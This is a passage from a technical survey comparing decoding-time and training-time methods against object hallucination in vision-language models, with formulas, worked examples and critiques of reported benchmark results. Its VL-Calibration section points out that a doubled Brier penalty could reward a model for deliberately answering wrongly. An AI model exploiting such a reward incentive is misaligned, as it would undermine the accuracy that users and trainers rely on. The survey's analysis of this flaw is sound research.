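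AvisC's advantage also disappeared in longer text. On AMBER's open descriptions, 46.4% of the unmodified model's sampled responses contained a hallucination, compared with 48.0% for AvisC, 46.4% for VCD, 40.2% for ICD and 39.0% for SID. Chen and colleagues suggest that contrastive methods change the rest of the caption in ways that make later errors more likely. All the methods they checked produced more adjectives, numbers and other descriptive words.

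To test this, they gave the unmodified model either a neutral or a richly descriptive opening for 120 images and let it continue. The continuations contained a false object 20.0% of the time after the neutral opening and 31.7% of the time after the descriptive one. The number of objects mentioned also rose, from 135 to 195, and the proportion of false ones hardly changed. The descriptive opening seems to have made the model name more objects without making each one more likely to be false.

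SID's 39.0% on AMBER is the best caption result for a contrastive method in this comparison, but its baseline is again sampling. When Wang, Yang and colleagues tested OPERA on AMBER, they measured 32.0% for the same model with greedy decoding and no second pass, although their other settings may have differed.

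## Correcting only the tokens that fail a check

Contrastive decoding applies its subtraction to almost every token, whether or not the token was likely to be false. Other methods first estimate how well the image supports each token and correct only, or mainly, those with low estimates. The result depends heavily on the accuracy of this check, because false tokens that pass stay in the caption and true tokens that fail may be replaced with false ones.

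### DeCo: earlier layers against the last one

In *MLLM Can See?*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) asked whether a model that names an absent object had recognized the right one at some point. They trained a classifier on each layer's internal vectors to predict whether a named object was in the image. The best classifier was right about 80% of the time even for absent objects, and the classifiers were more accurate on earlier layers than on the last ones.

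They then took the false objects from LLaVA-1.5-7B's captions of 500 COCO images and used the logit lens to track the competing words across layers. In one example, "umbrella" had a high probability from layer 18 but dropped sharply after layer 30 and ended up less probable than the false word "bird". True words that were more probable than the false one in an earlier layer were mostly so between layers 20 and 28. The analysis covers only cases in which a true word was among the last layer's likely candidates, so it does not show how often the model recognized nothing suitable.

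Their method, DeCo, gives the earlier layers a say. It takes the last layer's most probable candidates and finds the layer between 20 and 28 in which any of them reaches the highest probability. It then adds that layer's logits to the final ones:

new logit = final logit + α × p_max × logit in the selected layer

Here p_max is the highest probability in the selected layer and α is between 0.1 and 0.6. DeCo has no threshold, so it adjusts every token, but the selected layer has less influence when p_max is low.

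Suppose the last layer gives "cup" a logit of 2.0 and "book" 1.5, although the photograph shows only a book. The selected layer gives "cup" 1.0 and "book" 3.0, so p_max is 0.88. With α at 0.6, the new logits are 2.5 for "cup" and 3.1 for "book", and greedy decoding selects "book".

DeCo lowered both CHAIR scores on all four models when Wang and colleagues compared it with greedy decoding:

| Model | CHAIR-S, greedy | CHAIR-S, DeCo | CHAIR-I, greedy | CHAIR-I, DeCo |
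|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP | 58.8 | 41.2 | 23.7 | 14.4 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 31.8 | 27.0 | 9.9 | 8.8 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 45.0 | 37.8 | 14.7 | 11.1 |
| Qwen-VL | 46.0 | 42.2 | 12.5 | 10.7 |

With beam search on LLaVA-1.5, CHAIR-S fell from 48.8 to 33.0, compared with 44.6 for OPERA. The results don't include recall, but GPT-4o rated the captions about as detailed as those from greedy decoding.

The candidate that ranked highest in layers 20 to 28 was a true object only 61.7% of the time. In the other cases, DeCo strengthens a word that may be just as false. In the "bat" example from Shoby and colleagues, the earlier layers favored "rod" and "baseball", so adding their logits might not have helped. High values of α also made captions repeat words.

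The choice of layer matters more for some models than for others. When Wang and colleagues randomly shifted the layer by up to five positions, CHAIR-S on 200 images rose from 39.3 to 45.6 for InstructBLIP but only from 32.4 to 33.3 for MiniGPT-4.

### Dynamic Logits Calibration: a second opinion from CLIP

DeCo relies on the model's own reading of the image. Chen, He and colleagues (2025), in *Curing Semantic Drift*, use a separate network instead. Their method, Dynamic Logits Calibration (DLC), uses CLIP or a similar network to score how well a piece of text fits the image. It scores each of the 50 most probable candidates twice, once alone and once appended to the last eight tokens of the caption, and averages the two scores to get s. It compares s with a baseline B, the average score of the recent text:

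advantage = (s − B) / (1 − B)

strength λ = α × (1 − B)², with α = 3 by default

new logit = logit × exp(λ × sigmoid(advantage))

The sigmoid function turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and turns zero into 0.5. If B is 0.25, λ is 1.69, and the two candidates might come out as follows:

| Candidate | Logit | s | Advantage | Multiplier | New logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cup | 20.0 | 0.20 | −0.07 | 2.26 | 45.2 |
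| book | 19.5 | 0.28 | 0.04 | 2.36 | 46.1 |

"Book" wins because its logit grows slightly more. But the result depends on the general level of the logits, which shouldn't matter because softmax depends only on their differences. Logits of 2.0 and 1.5 give the same probabilities as 20.0 and 19.5, but the same multipliers turn 2.0 and 1.5 into 4.5 and 3.5, so "cup" wins.

Both multipliers are above 2, although the image supports only one of the words. If the two candidates had the same score as the baseline, DLC would multiply both logits by 2.32. The gap between them would grow from 0.5 to 1.16, and the probability of "cup" would rise from 62% to 76%. So DLC makes sampling closer to greedy even when CLIP scores both candidates equally.

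This matters because the main results compare DLC with sampling. CHAIR-S on LLaVA-1.5 fell from 52.3 to 38.4, on InstructBLIP from 56.2 to 51.8 and on MiniGPT-4 from 35.2 to 31.6. A test of different strengths on LLaVA-1.5 suggests that part of the gain comes from this sharpening:

| α | CHAIR-S, DLC with sampling | CHAIR-S, DLC with greedy decoding |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41.8 | 33.8 |
| 3 | 39.4 | 34.8 |
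| 5 | 37.5 | 36.8 |

A higher strength helps with sampling but hurts with greedy decoding, which sharpening cannot improve. The test has no unmodified greedy baseline, but other papers report greedy scores of 45 to 53 for this model, so the CLIP scores probably do remove some false objects.

Chen and colleagues do not directly test what happens when CLIP is wrong, but the formula suggests that DLC would then create errors. If the model gives the true word "book" a slightly higher probability than "cup", but CLIP scores "cup" higher, DLC can replace "book" with "cup". LLaVA-1.5's own vision encoder is also a CLIP network, so whatever caused a misreading, such as the papayas mistaken for apples, could also let it pass the check.

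Replacing the scorer made little difference on average. CHAIR-S on LLaVA-1.5 was 36.6 with the CLIP version LLaVA-1.5 uses, 39.4 with SigLIP and 37.8 with FG-CLIP. These averages do not show whether the shared misreadings survive.

DLC also intervenes most strongly when the baseline B is low. A low baseline can mean that the caption has drifted from the image, but it can also mean that CLIP does not recognize the scene, in which case DLC makes its strongest corrections using the least reliable scores. Many tokens are word fragments or words like "of", for which a match with the image means little. On MME, DLC slightly lowered the scores for code reasoning and calculation.

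### GACD: balancing the influence of image and text

Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025) introduced Gradient-based Influence-Aware Constrained Decoding (GACD) in *Mitigating Multimodal Hallucinations via Gradient-based Self-Reflection*, which they presented at CVPR in 2026. GACD measures how much the next token depends on each input token. It calculates how much the logits would change if the input token's vector changed slightly, and adds up the absolute values of these gradients. Adding these sums over groups of tokens gives the influence of the image, the prompt and the caption so far.

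GACD intervenes when the prompt or the caption has more influence than the image. It then runs a second pass, without the image for most words, and applies the contrastive formula from the previous section. Instead of a fixed strength, it computes α at each step so that image and text end up with equal influence:

(1 + α) × I_image − α × I′_image = (1 + α) × I_text − α × I′_text

I_text is the influence of the prompt or of the caption, whichever is larger, and the primes mark the second pass. Solving for α gives

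α = (I_text − I_image) / (I_image − I′_image + I′_text − I_text)

Suppose the image has an influence of 20 and the prompt 40, and the prompt's influence is 45 in the pass without the image. Then α = 20 / (20 − 0 + 45 − 40) = 0.8. The image's influence becomes 1.8 × 20 = 36, and the prompt's becomes 1.8 × 40 − 0.8 × 45 = 36. If the pass without the image gives "cup" a logit of 1.8 and "book" 0.3, the new logits are 2.16 and 2.46, so "book" now scores higher than "cup".

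The balance is only approximate because the derivation subtracts the influences like ordinary numbers, although each one is a sum of absolute values. When one gradient is subtracted from another, the sum of absolute values of the result can be larger than the difference between the two original sums, so the prompt's real influence in this example is at least 36. GACD also caps α, at 3 for captions, because values of 5 or more produced garbled text.

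For nouns, the second pass keeps the image tokens that most influenced the nouns already in the caption. Subtracting its output weakens those tokens' effect on the next noun, which should stop the model from naming a table because it has already named a chair. On 200 photographs that contained either a chair or a table, the model named the missing one 23.5% of the time. In 31.9% of these errors, the same image token had the most influence on both words, so this step directly targets about a third of them.

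GACD also has an early stopping rule, which ends the text when the image's share of the influence falls below a threshold near a possible end. The main comparisons use greedy decoding. These are the results on LLaVA-1.5 as Wang and colleagues add each part:

| Version | CHAIR-S | CHAIR-I | Recall | Caption length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 48.8 | 13.4 | 78.6% | 99.8 |
| Rebalancing | 46.4 | 11.6 | 79.0% | 95.6 |
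| Rebalancing and noun step | 46.2 | 11.3 | 79.4% | 95.5 |
| All three parts | 41.0 | 10.9 | 77.3% | 85.0 |

Early stopping accounts for two-thirds of the improvement in CHAIR-S, while rebalancing accounts for most of the improvement in CHAIR-I. Raising the stopping threshold from 7% to 12% lowers CHAIR-S to 23.5, but recall falls to 55.0%. In another table in the paper, early stopping affected only 8.7% of captions and shortened the average caption by 0.7 tokens, which does not match the drop in length here.

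On AMBER, GACD reduced the share of Qwen2-VL's descriptions that contained a hallucination from 54.8% to 44.7% and slightly raised coverage. For InternVL2, the share fell only from 59.0% to 57.8%. AMBER's yes/no results for LLaVA-1.5 are less certain because the four scores with GACD are identical to those for an unmodified LLaVA-1.6, which is probably a copying error.

The check measures how strongly a token depends on the image, not whether the token is correct. When a model mistakes papayas for apples, the word "apple" depends strongly on the image and passes the check. On POPE, the image already accounted for more than half of the influence in InternVL2. GACD rarely intervened there, and accuracy on the adversarial split stayed at 85.8%.

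### Gates that depend on the model's uncertainty

Hallucinated words tend to have lower probabilities than correct ones, so a simpler check is to intervene when the model is unsure. Fazli, Wei and Zhu (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models via Adaptive Attention Calibration*, do this with Confidence-Aware Attention Calibration (CAAC). If the most probable token has a probability p below 0.25, CAAC multiplies the raw attention scores of the image tokens by

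λ = 1 × p + 1.5 × (1 − p)

and runs the step again. Because p is below 0.25 whenever this happens, λ is always between 1.375 and 1.5. The correction is therefore close to an on/off switch. It affected 14% of tokens.

Another part of CAAC acts on every token. It records how the model spreads its attention over a blank image and uses this pattern to even out attention to real images in the first ten layers.

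CAAC lowered CHAIR-S on LLaVA-1.5 from 55.2 to 39.2 and CHAIR-I from 17.6 to 10.4. Recall stayed at about 74%, although the captions were a fifth shorter. Fazli and colleagues do not state which decoding method they used for the unmodified model, and the baseline CHAIR-S of 55.2 is higher than the greedy decoding scores in other papers, so different decoding may explain part of the gain.

The uncertainty gate also cannot explain the gain on POPE, where accuracy on the random split rose from 83.8% to 88.5%. If "yes" and "no" share nearly all the probability, the more likely answer has about half or more, well above the gate's threshold of 0.25. The improvement must come from the smoothing or the decoding.

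*Entropy-Gated Dynamic Rectification for Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (Alvi, Shuvo and colleagues, 2026) uses uncertainty to adjust an existing check. The method first computes a visual direction, which is the average difference between the model's hidden states with the image and with the image masked, and removes its component along a language-prior direction. The risk of a state is its negative cosine similarity with this visual direction. If the risk exceeds a threshold τ of −0.094, the method adds 1.1 times the direction to the state at layer 30.

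Their method, EGDR, lowers the threshold after an uncertain step. It divides the entropy of the previous step by the maximum possible entropy and rescales the result, so that 0.008 becomes e = 0 and 0.059 becomes e = 1, with values outside that range cut off. The threshold is then

τ_eff = τ − 0.5 × e × |τ|

At e = 1 it is −0.141. The comparison uses greedy decoding on LLaVA-1.5-7B:

| Version | Steps corrected | CHAIR-S | CHAIR-I |
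|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 0% | 53.0 | 15.3 |
| Fixed threshold | 21.0% | 32.0 | 14.3 |
| Lower fixed threshold | 58.2% | 30.5 | 14.0 |
| EGDR | 58.0% | 29.0 | 13.6 |

Most of the gain comes from the steering, which works without an entropy gate. The lower fixed threshold is a good control because it intervenes as often as EGDR, and the comparison shows that timing accounts for only 1.5 points. Alvi and colleagues describe the scores as averages over ten sets of 500 images, but every CHAIR-S score is a whole or half number, which is very unlikely for an average over 5,000 captions unless they rounded it. If the real sample was 200 captions, a difference of 1.5 points would be three captions.

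EGDR also reduced one CHAIR score, the share of captions containing a false object, by 45%, but it reduced the other, the share of false objects among all objects mentioned, by only 11%. The captions may name fewer objects overall, or the errors may be concentrated in fewer captions. Recall would help distinguish these explanations, but the paper doesn't report it.

### A false token with low entropy

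Neither uncertainty gate handles a confident hallucination well. Suppose a model has written "A dog sleeps on a couch next to a book and a" and gives the false next word "cup" a probability of 97%. The entropy at this step is close to zero. CAAC's gate requires a top probability below 25%, so it would not trigger here, or even if "cup" had a probability of 30%.

EGDR looks at the step before, where the model wrote "a". If "a" had a probability of 99% and one other word had 1%, the entropy was 0.056. LLaVA-1.5 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and therefore a maximum entropy of 10.4, so the normalized value is 0.005. This is below the lower limit, and the threshold stays at −0.094:

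| Previous step | Normalized entropy | Threshold | Correction at a risk of −0.12 | Correction at a risk of −0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "a" at 99% | 0.005 | −0.094 | No | Yes |
| Two words at 50% each | 0.067 | −0.141 | Yes | Yes |

EGDR can still correct "cup" if the risk is high enough on its own. At a risk of −0.12, however, the correction depends on whether the previous word was hard to predict, which has little to do with whether "cup" is correct. When a false token is itself uncertain, its entropy lowers the threshold only for the next token, after the false one is already in the caption.

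Even when the check triggers a correction, the correction may not remove "cup", because the steering direction is the same for every photograph and contains no information about which objects are in this one.

### Rescoring what the model has written

HaloProbe estimates the probability that an object word is correct and leaves the model's internal computation unchanged. Zohrabi and colleagues showed that position and repetition distort averages of attention, so they train two separate estimators. One estimates a probability g from external features such as the word's position and whether the caption has mentioned the object before. The other estimates a probability f from attention and confidence, using training data balanced so that the external features no longer predict the answer. The combined score is

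P(correct) = f × g / (f × g + (1 − f) × (1 − g))

Suppose the internal signals are unfavorable, with f at 0.3. Early in a caption, where most objects are correct, g might be 0.9, which gives a score of 79%. Late in the caption, g might be 0.4, and the same f gives a score of 22%.

Zohrabi and colleagues use these scores to rank candidate captions during beam search or to correct a finished caption. They argue that intervening inside the model often harms fluency and that the model's ordinary candidates already include good captions. Ranking cannot remove a false object that appears in every candidate.

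The estimate g also depends on captions describing objects in the usual order. As described earlier, hallucinations move toward the beginning of the caption when a prompt asks for the least obvious objects first. A g trained on ordinary captions would then rate the wrong words as reliable.

*OmniConfess* rescores a finished answer with one source of evidence removed at a time. For each token, it computes a margin F, the log-probability of the written token minus that of an alternative. The image's contribution κ is F with the image minus F without it.

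For yes/no questions, the method replaces the original margin with the contribution of the relevant evidence. If only the image is relevant, the method keeps the answer when the image made it more likely and changes it when the image made it less likely. This is equivalent to contrastive decoding with an infinitely large α, since the original margin no longer affects the answer.

| Question about a dining table | F with the image | F without the image | κ | Final answer |
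|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a cup? (absent) | 1.5 | 1.8 | −0.3 | Changes from "yes" to "no" |
| Is there a plate? (present) | 4.0 | 4.2 | −0.2 | Changes from "yes" to "no" |

The second change is wrong. The model expected a plate so strongly that seeing one did not make it more certain.

For longer answers, the method calculates a revision risk, expands the risky tokens to whole words and has the model rewrite those passages. With the image as the only evidence, the risk is

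risk = max(−κ, 0) + max(max(F without the image, 0) − max(κ, 0), 0)

If "cup" has a margin of 0.5 over its alternative with the image and 1.5 without it, κ is −1.0 and the risk is 1.0 + 1.5 = 2.5. But "butter" after "peanut" might have a margin of 6 in both cases, so κ is 0 and the risk is 6. The formula therefore also flags words that are easy to predict from the text. After a false alarm, the model may write the same word again, so the mistake does less harm here than in a yes/no answer.

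The tests use 3,540 difficult examples with text, images, audio and video. With Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, F1 on yes/no questions about images rose from 71.7 to 89.6, compared with 72.1 for VCD. On free-form questions about images it rose from 34.2 to 43.1. F1 on the yes/no questions rose less for stronger models, from 83.4 to 87.5 with Qwen3-Omni-30B and from 83.1 to 84.7 with Nemotron-3-Nano-Omni-30B. The method also uses task-specific prompts, for example telling the model to acknowledge missing visual details, and these prompts could contribute to the gains.

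### Repairing the internal state

Some methods remove the components of a model's internal vectors that accompany hallucination. Zhao, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *From Suppression to Repair*, object that the model also uses these components when it describes images correctly. Their method, ResOT, instead moves the components toward their usual values in correct descriptions. This changes the state from which the model predicts the next word, rather than replacing words directly.

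They collect the model's internal vectors for 5,000 pairs of correct and hallucinated descriptions. From these they find the main directions of the hallucinated vectors and remove any part that lies along the main directions of the correct ones. Within the remaining directions, they fit a Gaussian distribution to each group. Optimal transport then gives the mapping that turns one distribution into the other with the least movement. In one dimension, with means m and standard deviations sd, it is

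target = m_correct + (sd_correct / sd_hallucinated) × (z − m_hallucinated)

If the hallucinated values have a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 2, and the correct ones have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, a value of 6 gets the target 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2. Suppression would set every value to zero, erasing variation that correct descriptions also have.

A gate sets how far the value moves, based on how likely the value is under each distribution. The gate is almost 1 for a value of 6, which is far more likely under the hallucinated distribution, and 0.14 for a value of 1. Because the gate never reaches zero, ResOT also slightly changes correct states.

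Zhao and colleagues compare ResOT with greedy decoding on LLaVA-1.5, mPLUG-Owl2 and InstructBLIP. CHAIR-S fell by 13.9% to 46.8%, and the average MME score rose by 5.9%. BLEU-1, which measures overlap with human captions, rose by 27.7% on average. This overlap can also rise when a caption becomes shorter and closer to the brief human ones, so the increase is weak evidence of better descriptions.

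ResOT learns its distributions from the ends of complete descriptions but applies them at every word. The two groups of vectors also overlap, so if the state before a false "cup" resembles those from correct descriptions, the gate stays nearly closed and the model can still write "cup".

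## Training models not to be confident without visual support

Decoding methods leave a model's weights unchanged, so the model still favors the same false words. Training can change the weights by penalizing confidence that the image does not support, but the method must first identify which words in a bad answer to penalize.

### One reward for hundreds of tokens

In reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to the same question and a program scores each one. Training then makes the tokens of the better answers more likely and those of the worse answers less likely. The usual algorithm for this is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which compares each answer with the rest of its group:

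advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

If right answers get a reward of 1, wrong answers get 0, and half the group is right, then the right answers have an advantage of +1 and the wrong answers have an advantage of −1. Every token in an answer gets the same advantage.

Suppose a model is asked how many objects lie next to a sleeping dog, and the photograph shows only a book there. The model writes "A dog sleeps on a gray couch next to a book and a cup, so the answer is two." The mistake is "cup", but "dog", "gray" and "couch" get the same reward of −1. Over many answers, the unfair penalty on words like "dog" partly evens out, because they also appear in right answers. But if the question is about the color of the couch, the false cup appears in right and wrong answers alike, so the reward does not train the model to stop mentioning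 it.

Zhang and Liao (2026), in *Reinforcing Multimodal Reasoning via Token-Level Perception-Grounded Advantage Estimation*, estimated how many tokens are responsible for wrong answers. They collected 12,800 answers from Qwen2.5-VL-7B to 100 reasoning questions and measured each token's entropy and its dependence on the image. In wrong answers, 7.64% of tokens, or about 42 in an answer of average length, had values far from those typical of right answers. Annotators examined 200 of these outliers and classified 68.5% as perception errors and 18.8% as reasoning errors. They did not examine ordinary tokens from the same answers, so the study does not show how many errors the method misses.

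### Token Preference Optimization

Preference optimization avoids scoring answers one by one. Each training example contains an image, a prompt, a preferred answer and a rejected one. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), the most common version, computes how much more likely each answer has become since training began and widens the gap between the two:

gain(answer) = log-probability now − log-probability at the start

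loss = −log σ(β × (gain(preferred) − gain(rejected)))

Here σ is the sigmoid function and β sets the strength. An answer's gain is the sum of its tokens' gains. If two answers are identical up to "a book and a", the gains of the shared words cancel, and the loss depends only on the tokens that follow. But most pairs differ in many places, including some unrelated to hallucination.

Gu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Token Preference Optimization with Self-Calibrated Visual-Anchored Rewards for Hallucination Mitigation*, add a measure of each token's dependence on the image. Like visual contrastive decoding, their method (TPO) runs the model on a clean and a noisy copy of the image. A token's score s is its logit with the clean image minus its logit with the noisy one. The score determines a factor c:

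c = 0.5 + σ(s) in the preferred answer

c = 1.5 − σ(s) in the rejected answer

A score s of zero gives a factor c of 1, and a score of 2 for "book" in the preferred answer gives 1.38. TPO adds log(current c / initial c) to each token's gain, so training lowers the loss by raising c in the preferred answer and lowering it in the rejected one. Both changes require a higher s, so TPO trains the model to make every token depend more on the image, even a false "cup" in the rejected answer. The ordinary DPO term also makes "cup" less likely when the model sees the clean image.

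Gu and colleagues trained on 5,000 preference pairs. In the table, MMHal-Bench is a set of 96 open questions whose answers GPT-4 judges, and the last column is accuracy on HallusionBench questions about edited images:

| Model | Training | AMBER F1 | MMHal-Bench, hallucinated answers | HallusionBench, edited images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | None | 74.3 | 61.5% | 41.2% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | DPO | 82.1 | 58.3% | 37.2% |
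| LLaVA-1.5-7B | TPO | 85.0 | 51.0% | 48.4% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | None | 73.1 | 53.1% | 36.5% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | DPO | 86.9 | 51.0% | 43.5% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | TPO | 88.0 | 45.8% | 46.1% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | None | 90.0 | 29.0% | 48.8% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | DPO | 90.0 | 28.1% | 49.3% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | TPO | 89.9 | 18.8% | 50.0% |

Ordinary DPO achieves most of TPO's AMBER gain on both LLaVA models, and neither method improves Qwen2-VL's AMBER score. TPO's advantage over DPO is clearer on MMHal-Bench, but nine points there is only nine answers.

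In a control experiment, Gu and colleagues put the second image through the usual file conversion but added no noise. LLaVA-1.5-7B then had an AMBER F1 of 82.6, about the same as with DPO. But its accuracy on all HallusionBench questions was 49.4%, compared with 43.8% for DPO and 50.2% for full TPO. This complicates the explanation, because most of TPO's gain over DPO on that benchmark did not need the noise.

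After training, the average score of nouns and adjectives in LLaVA-1.5-7B's answers rose from 1.48 to 5.67. Gu and colleagues take this as a sign of better alignment with the image, but the score of all other tokens also rose, from 0.83 to 4.59. Because the score uses raw logits, adding 4 to every logit in the clean pass would raise every score by 4 without changing any probability, so much of the increase may have no effect on what the model writes. The share of attention on the image did rise, from 14% to 17%.

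Training on preferences between whole answers can also work well against hallucination. *Mitigating Multimodal Hallucination via Phase-wise Self-reward* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compiles AMBER results for LLaVA-1.5-7B. In these results, a preference method called RLAIF-V cut the share of descriptions with a hallucination from 36.4% to 16.0%, while coverage of the objects in the image fell only from 51.0% to 50.2%. Visual contrastive decoding and M3ID cut the share to 27.8% and 26.0%, with lower coverage. The comparison combines methods with different training data, but it shows that large gains do not require a separate reward for each token.

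### VL-Calibration: confidence in seeing and in reasoning

Preference training teaches a model which answer is better, but not how likely its own answer is to be right. *VL-Calibration* (Xiao, Xu and Gan, 2026) trains models to state that likelihood. The model describes the image, reasons about it and answers the question, then gives two confidence scores from 0 to 10, one for what it saw and one for its reasoning. A single score could not distinguish a misread image from a mistake in the reasoning.

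The method rescales both scores to between 0 and 1 and combines them with the harmonic mean, which is high only if both scores are. For example, a visual confidence of 0.3 and a reasoning confidence of 0.9 give 0.45, whereas the ordinary average would be 0.6.

The training reward subtracts a Brier penalty, the squared difference between the model's stated confidence and the result, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. At a confidence of 0.9, the penalty is 0.81 for a wrong answer and 0.01 for a right one. At 0.3, it is 0.09 for a wrong answer and 0.49 for a right one. The average penalty is lowest when the confidence equals the chance of being right. For a model that is right 70% of the time, the average penalty is 0.21 if it always states 0.7, 0.25 if it always states 0.9 and 0.30 if it always states 1.0.

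The full reward is

reward = accuracy − 2 × Brier penalty − 0.4 × visual penalty

Doubling the Brier penalty can reward a model for deliberately answering wrongly, a side effect that Xiao and colleagues do not discuss. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of being right and reports 30% confidence. The first two reward terms then average 0.30 − 2 × 0.21 = −0.12, whereas a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence would earn 0. The wrong answer earns more whenever the chance of being right is below 50%. RLCR, an earlier method with a single confidence score, weights accuracy and the Brier penalty equally, so the honest answer earns 0.09, more than the deliberately wrong one. Accuracy rose in the experiments, so the models probably did not give deliberately wrong answers much.

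### Estimating visual certainty without labels

The visual penalty needs a target for the visual confidence, but the training data does not record whether the model described an image correctly. Xiao and colleagues estimate it from two signals. They mask a random 80% of the image patches and measure how much the next-token probabilities change, using KL divergence. They also compute the entropy of the probabilities with the full image. The certainty score is high if the description depends on the image and the model is sure of its words:

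certainty score = log(KL divergence) − log(entropy)

They compare this score with the average of the training batch and convert the result to a target between 0 and 1. The visual penalty is the squared difference between this target and the stated visual confidence. A description with an average score always gets a target of 0.5, even if every description in the batch is correct. The model therefore learns to give visual confidences that rank descriptions rather than state the probability that each is right.

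Xiao and colleagues tested the certainty score on 1,500 captions by Qwen3-VL-4B, with Gemini 3 Pro as the judge. It distinguished correct captions from incorrect ones with an AUROC of 74.6%, better than entropy, KL divergence or repeated sampling. But the score is a ratio, so very different tokens can have the same value. The following examples apply the formula to invented probabilities, with one alternative to each word:

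| Next word | Probability, full image | Probability, masked image | KL divergence | Entropy | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "cup" (false) | 97% | 90% | 0.037 | 0.135 | −1.30 |
| "book" (true) | 50% | 22% | 0.188 | 0.693 | −1.30 |
| "cup" (false) | 99.9% | 99% | 0.007 | 0.008 | −0.16 |

In the first row, the model would have written "cup" almost regardless of the image. In the second, the image makes "book" more than twice as likely, but the prediction is still uncertain, and both words have the same score. In the third, the prediction depends even less on the image yet has the highest score. As entropy approaches zero, a tiny change in the probabilities is enough to make a token look well supported. The formula can therefore miss a confident hallucination that comes from the language prior, which is the kind of error it is meant to catch.

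A high KL divergence doesn't guarantee a correct word either, because a false word that comes from a misread part of the image also depends on the image.

### Reweighting single tokens

VL-Calibration also uses the certainty score to adjust the advantages of single tokens. It does this only for tokens in the image description, and only if the answer has a negative advantage:

new advantage = advantage × (1 + 0.1 × (1 − 2 × certainty))

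Here, certainty is the token's score converted to a number between 0 and 1. If the answer's advantage is −1, a token with a certainty of 0 gets −1.1 and a token with a certainty of 1 gets −0.9. The adjustment never exceeds 10%, so correct words in a wrong answer still get at least 90% of the original penalty. In the table above, the first "cup" and "book" would get the same adjustment, and the most confident "cup" would get the mildest penalty of the three.

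Xiao and colleagues tested the components on Qwen3-VL-4B, averaging over 13 benchmarks, most of them in mathematics and science:

| Training | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.6% | 0.421 |
| RLCR (one confidence score) | 70.4% | 0.167 |
| Two scores, no visual penalty | 70.1% | 0.164 |
| Visual penalty, entropy only | 68.8% | 0.119 |
| Visual penalty, KL divergence only | 70.9% | 0.124 |
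| Visual penalty, both signals | 71.5% | 0.121 |
| Both signals and token reweighting | 72.7% | 0.098 |

The full method lowers expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.421 to 0.098, but RLCR alone achieves nearly four-fifths of that reduction. Part of the reduction comes from more accurate answers. The untrained model was overconfident, and if this was true at every confidence level, its average confidence was roughly 94%. At that confidence, raising accuracy to 70.4% would by itself lower ECE to about 0.23.

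Asking for two scores has no effect without the visual penalty. Token reweighting adds 1.2 points of accuracy and lowers ECE by 0.023, a surprisingly large effect for an adjustment of at most 10%. Xiao and colleagues repeated the evaluation with five random seeds but do not report repeating the training, so some of this difference may come from variation between training runs.

Accuracy was 2.3 points higher than the strongest baseline's on the 4-billion-parameter model and 3.0 points higher on the 8-billion-parameter model, where expected calibration error (ECE) fell to 0.071. In the paper's text, the ECE of the untrained 8-billion-parameter model is 0.204, but that model's ECEs on the individual benchmarks average 0.401.

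The gains depend on how much of the image the method masks. Accuracy was 65.0% with 20% of the image masked and 69.1% with the whole image masked. RLCR, which uses no masking, reached 70.4%, so using a poor estimate of visual certainty can be worse than using none.

### Which tokens should learn the most

Other token-level reinforcement learning methods make much larger adjustments. *Not All Tokens See Equally* presents PGPO, which measures how strongly each token depends on the image and scales these scores to between 0 and 1 within each answer. Tokens that score below 0.4 get a weight between 0 and 1, and those above it get a weight of up to 3. PGPO then rescales the weights so that they average 1. On Qwen2.5-VL-7B, average accuracy on reasoning benchmarks rose from 52.7% with DAPO, a variant of GRPO, to 54.7% with PGPO. In a test on the 3-billion-parameter model, reducing the weight of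 image-independent tokens helped more than increasing the weight of image-dependent tokens.

PGPO and VL-Calibration treat hallucinations from the language prior in opposite ways. Suppose "cup" has an image dependence of 0.1 and appears in an answer with an advantage of −1. PGPO multiplies the penalty on it by 0.25 before rescaling, while VL-Calibration would increase the penalty if the certainty score were low. Because hallucinated objects depend less on the image than real ones on average, PGPO tends to reduce the penalty on hallucinated words in wrong answers. This may matter little in geometry problems, where the important errors are misread numbers and angles.

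Zhang and Liao's method, TPAE, avoids the problem with the ratio by keeping image dependence and entropy as separate values. The distinction is useful because, in their data, entropy fell in right answers as tokens depended more on the image, but stayed high in wrong answers. For each token that appears in the right answers to a question, TPAE records the usual range of both values. It subtracts up to 0.5 from the advantage of any token far outside this range. A token five standard deviations from the center would lose 0.38, so an advantage of −1 would become −1.38.

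Compared with GRPO, TPAE raised average accuracy on seven reasoning benchmarks from 43.9% to 47.6% on Qwen2.5-VL-7B and from 58.3% to 60.6% on Qwen3-VL-8B. However, it adds no penalty to a token that never appears in a right answer, because there is nothing to compare it with. If only the wrong answers mention a cup, TPAE penalizes "cup" no more than the words around it.

### Training on image-negative tokens

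*Reducing Object Hallucination in LVLMs via Emphasizing Image-negative Tokens* applies token weights to ordinary training on written captions, without any rewards. For each token in a training caption, it compares the probability p with the clean image and the probability p′ with a very noisy one:

dependence = (p − p′) / max(p, p′)

Tokens with a dependence above 0.25 are image-positive, and those below −0.25 are image-negative, meaning the image makes them less likely. A token whose probability falls from 50% with the noisy image to 20% with the clean one has a dependence of −0.6. By default, the method gives it about 1.35 times the weight of a token with a dependence of zero or more.

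Since image-positive tokens carry the visual information, emphasizing them might seem the better choice. The paper tested both options on newly fine-tuned models. The table shows CHAIR-S, followed by recall in percent:

| Model and training data | Equal weights | More weight on image-positive | More weight on image-negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, 23,000 examples | 54.2 / 78.3 | 56.8 / 78.6 | 51.2 / 78.4 |
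| LLaVA-1.5-7B, 150,000 examples | 57.0 / 78.7 | 52.2 / 79.3 | 48.8 / 77.6 |
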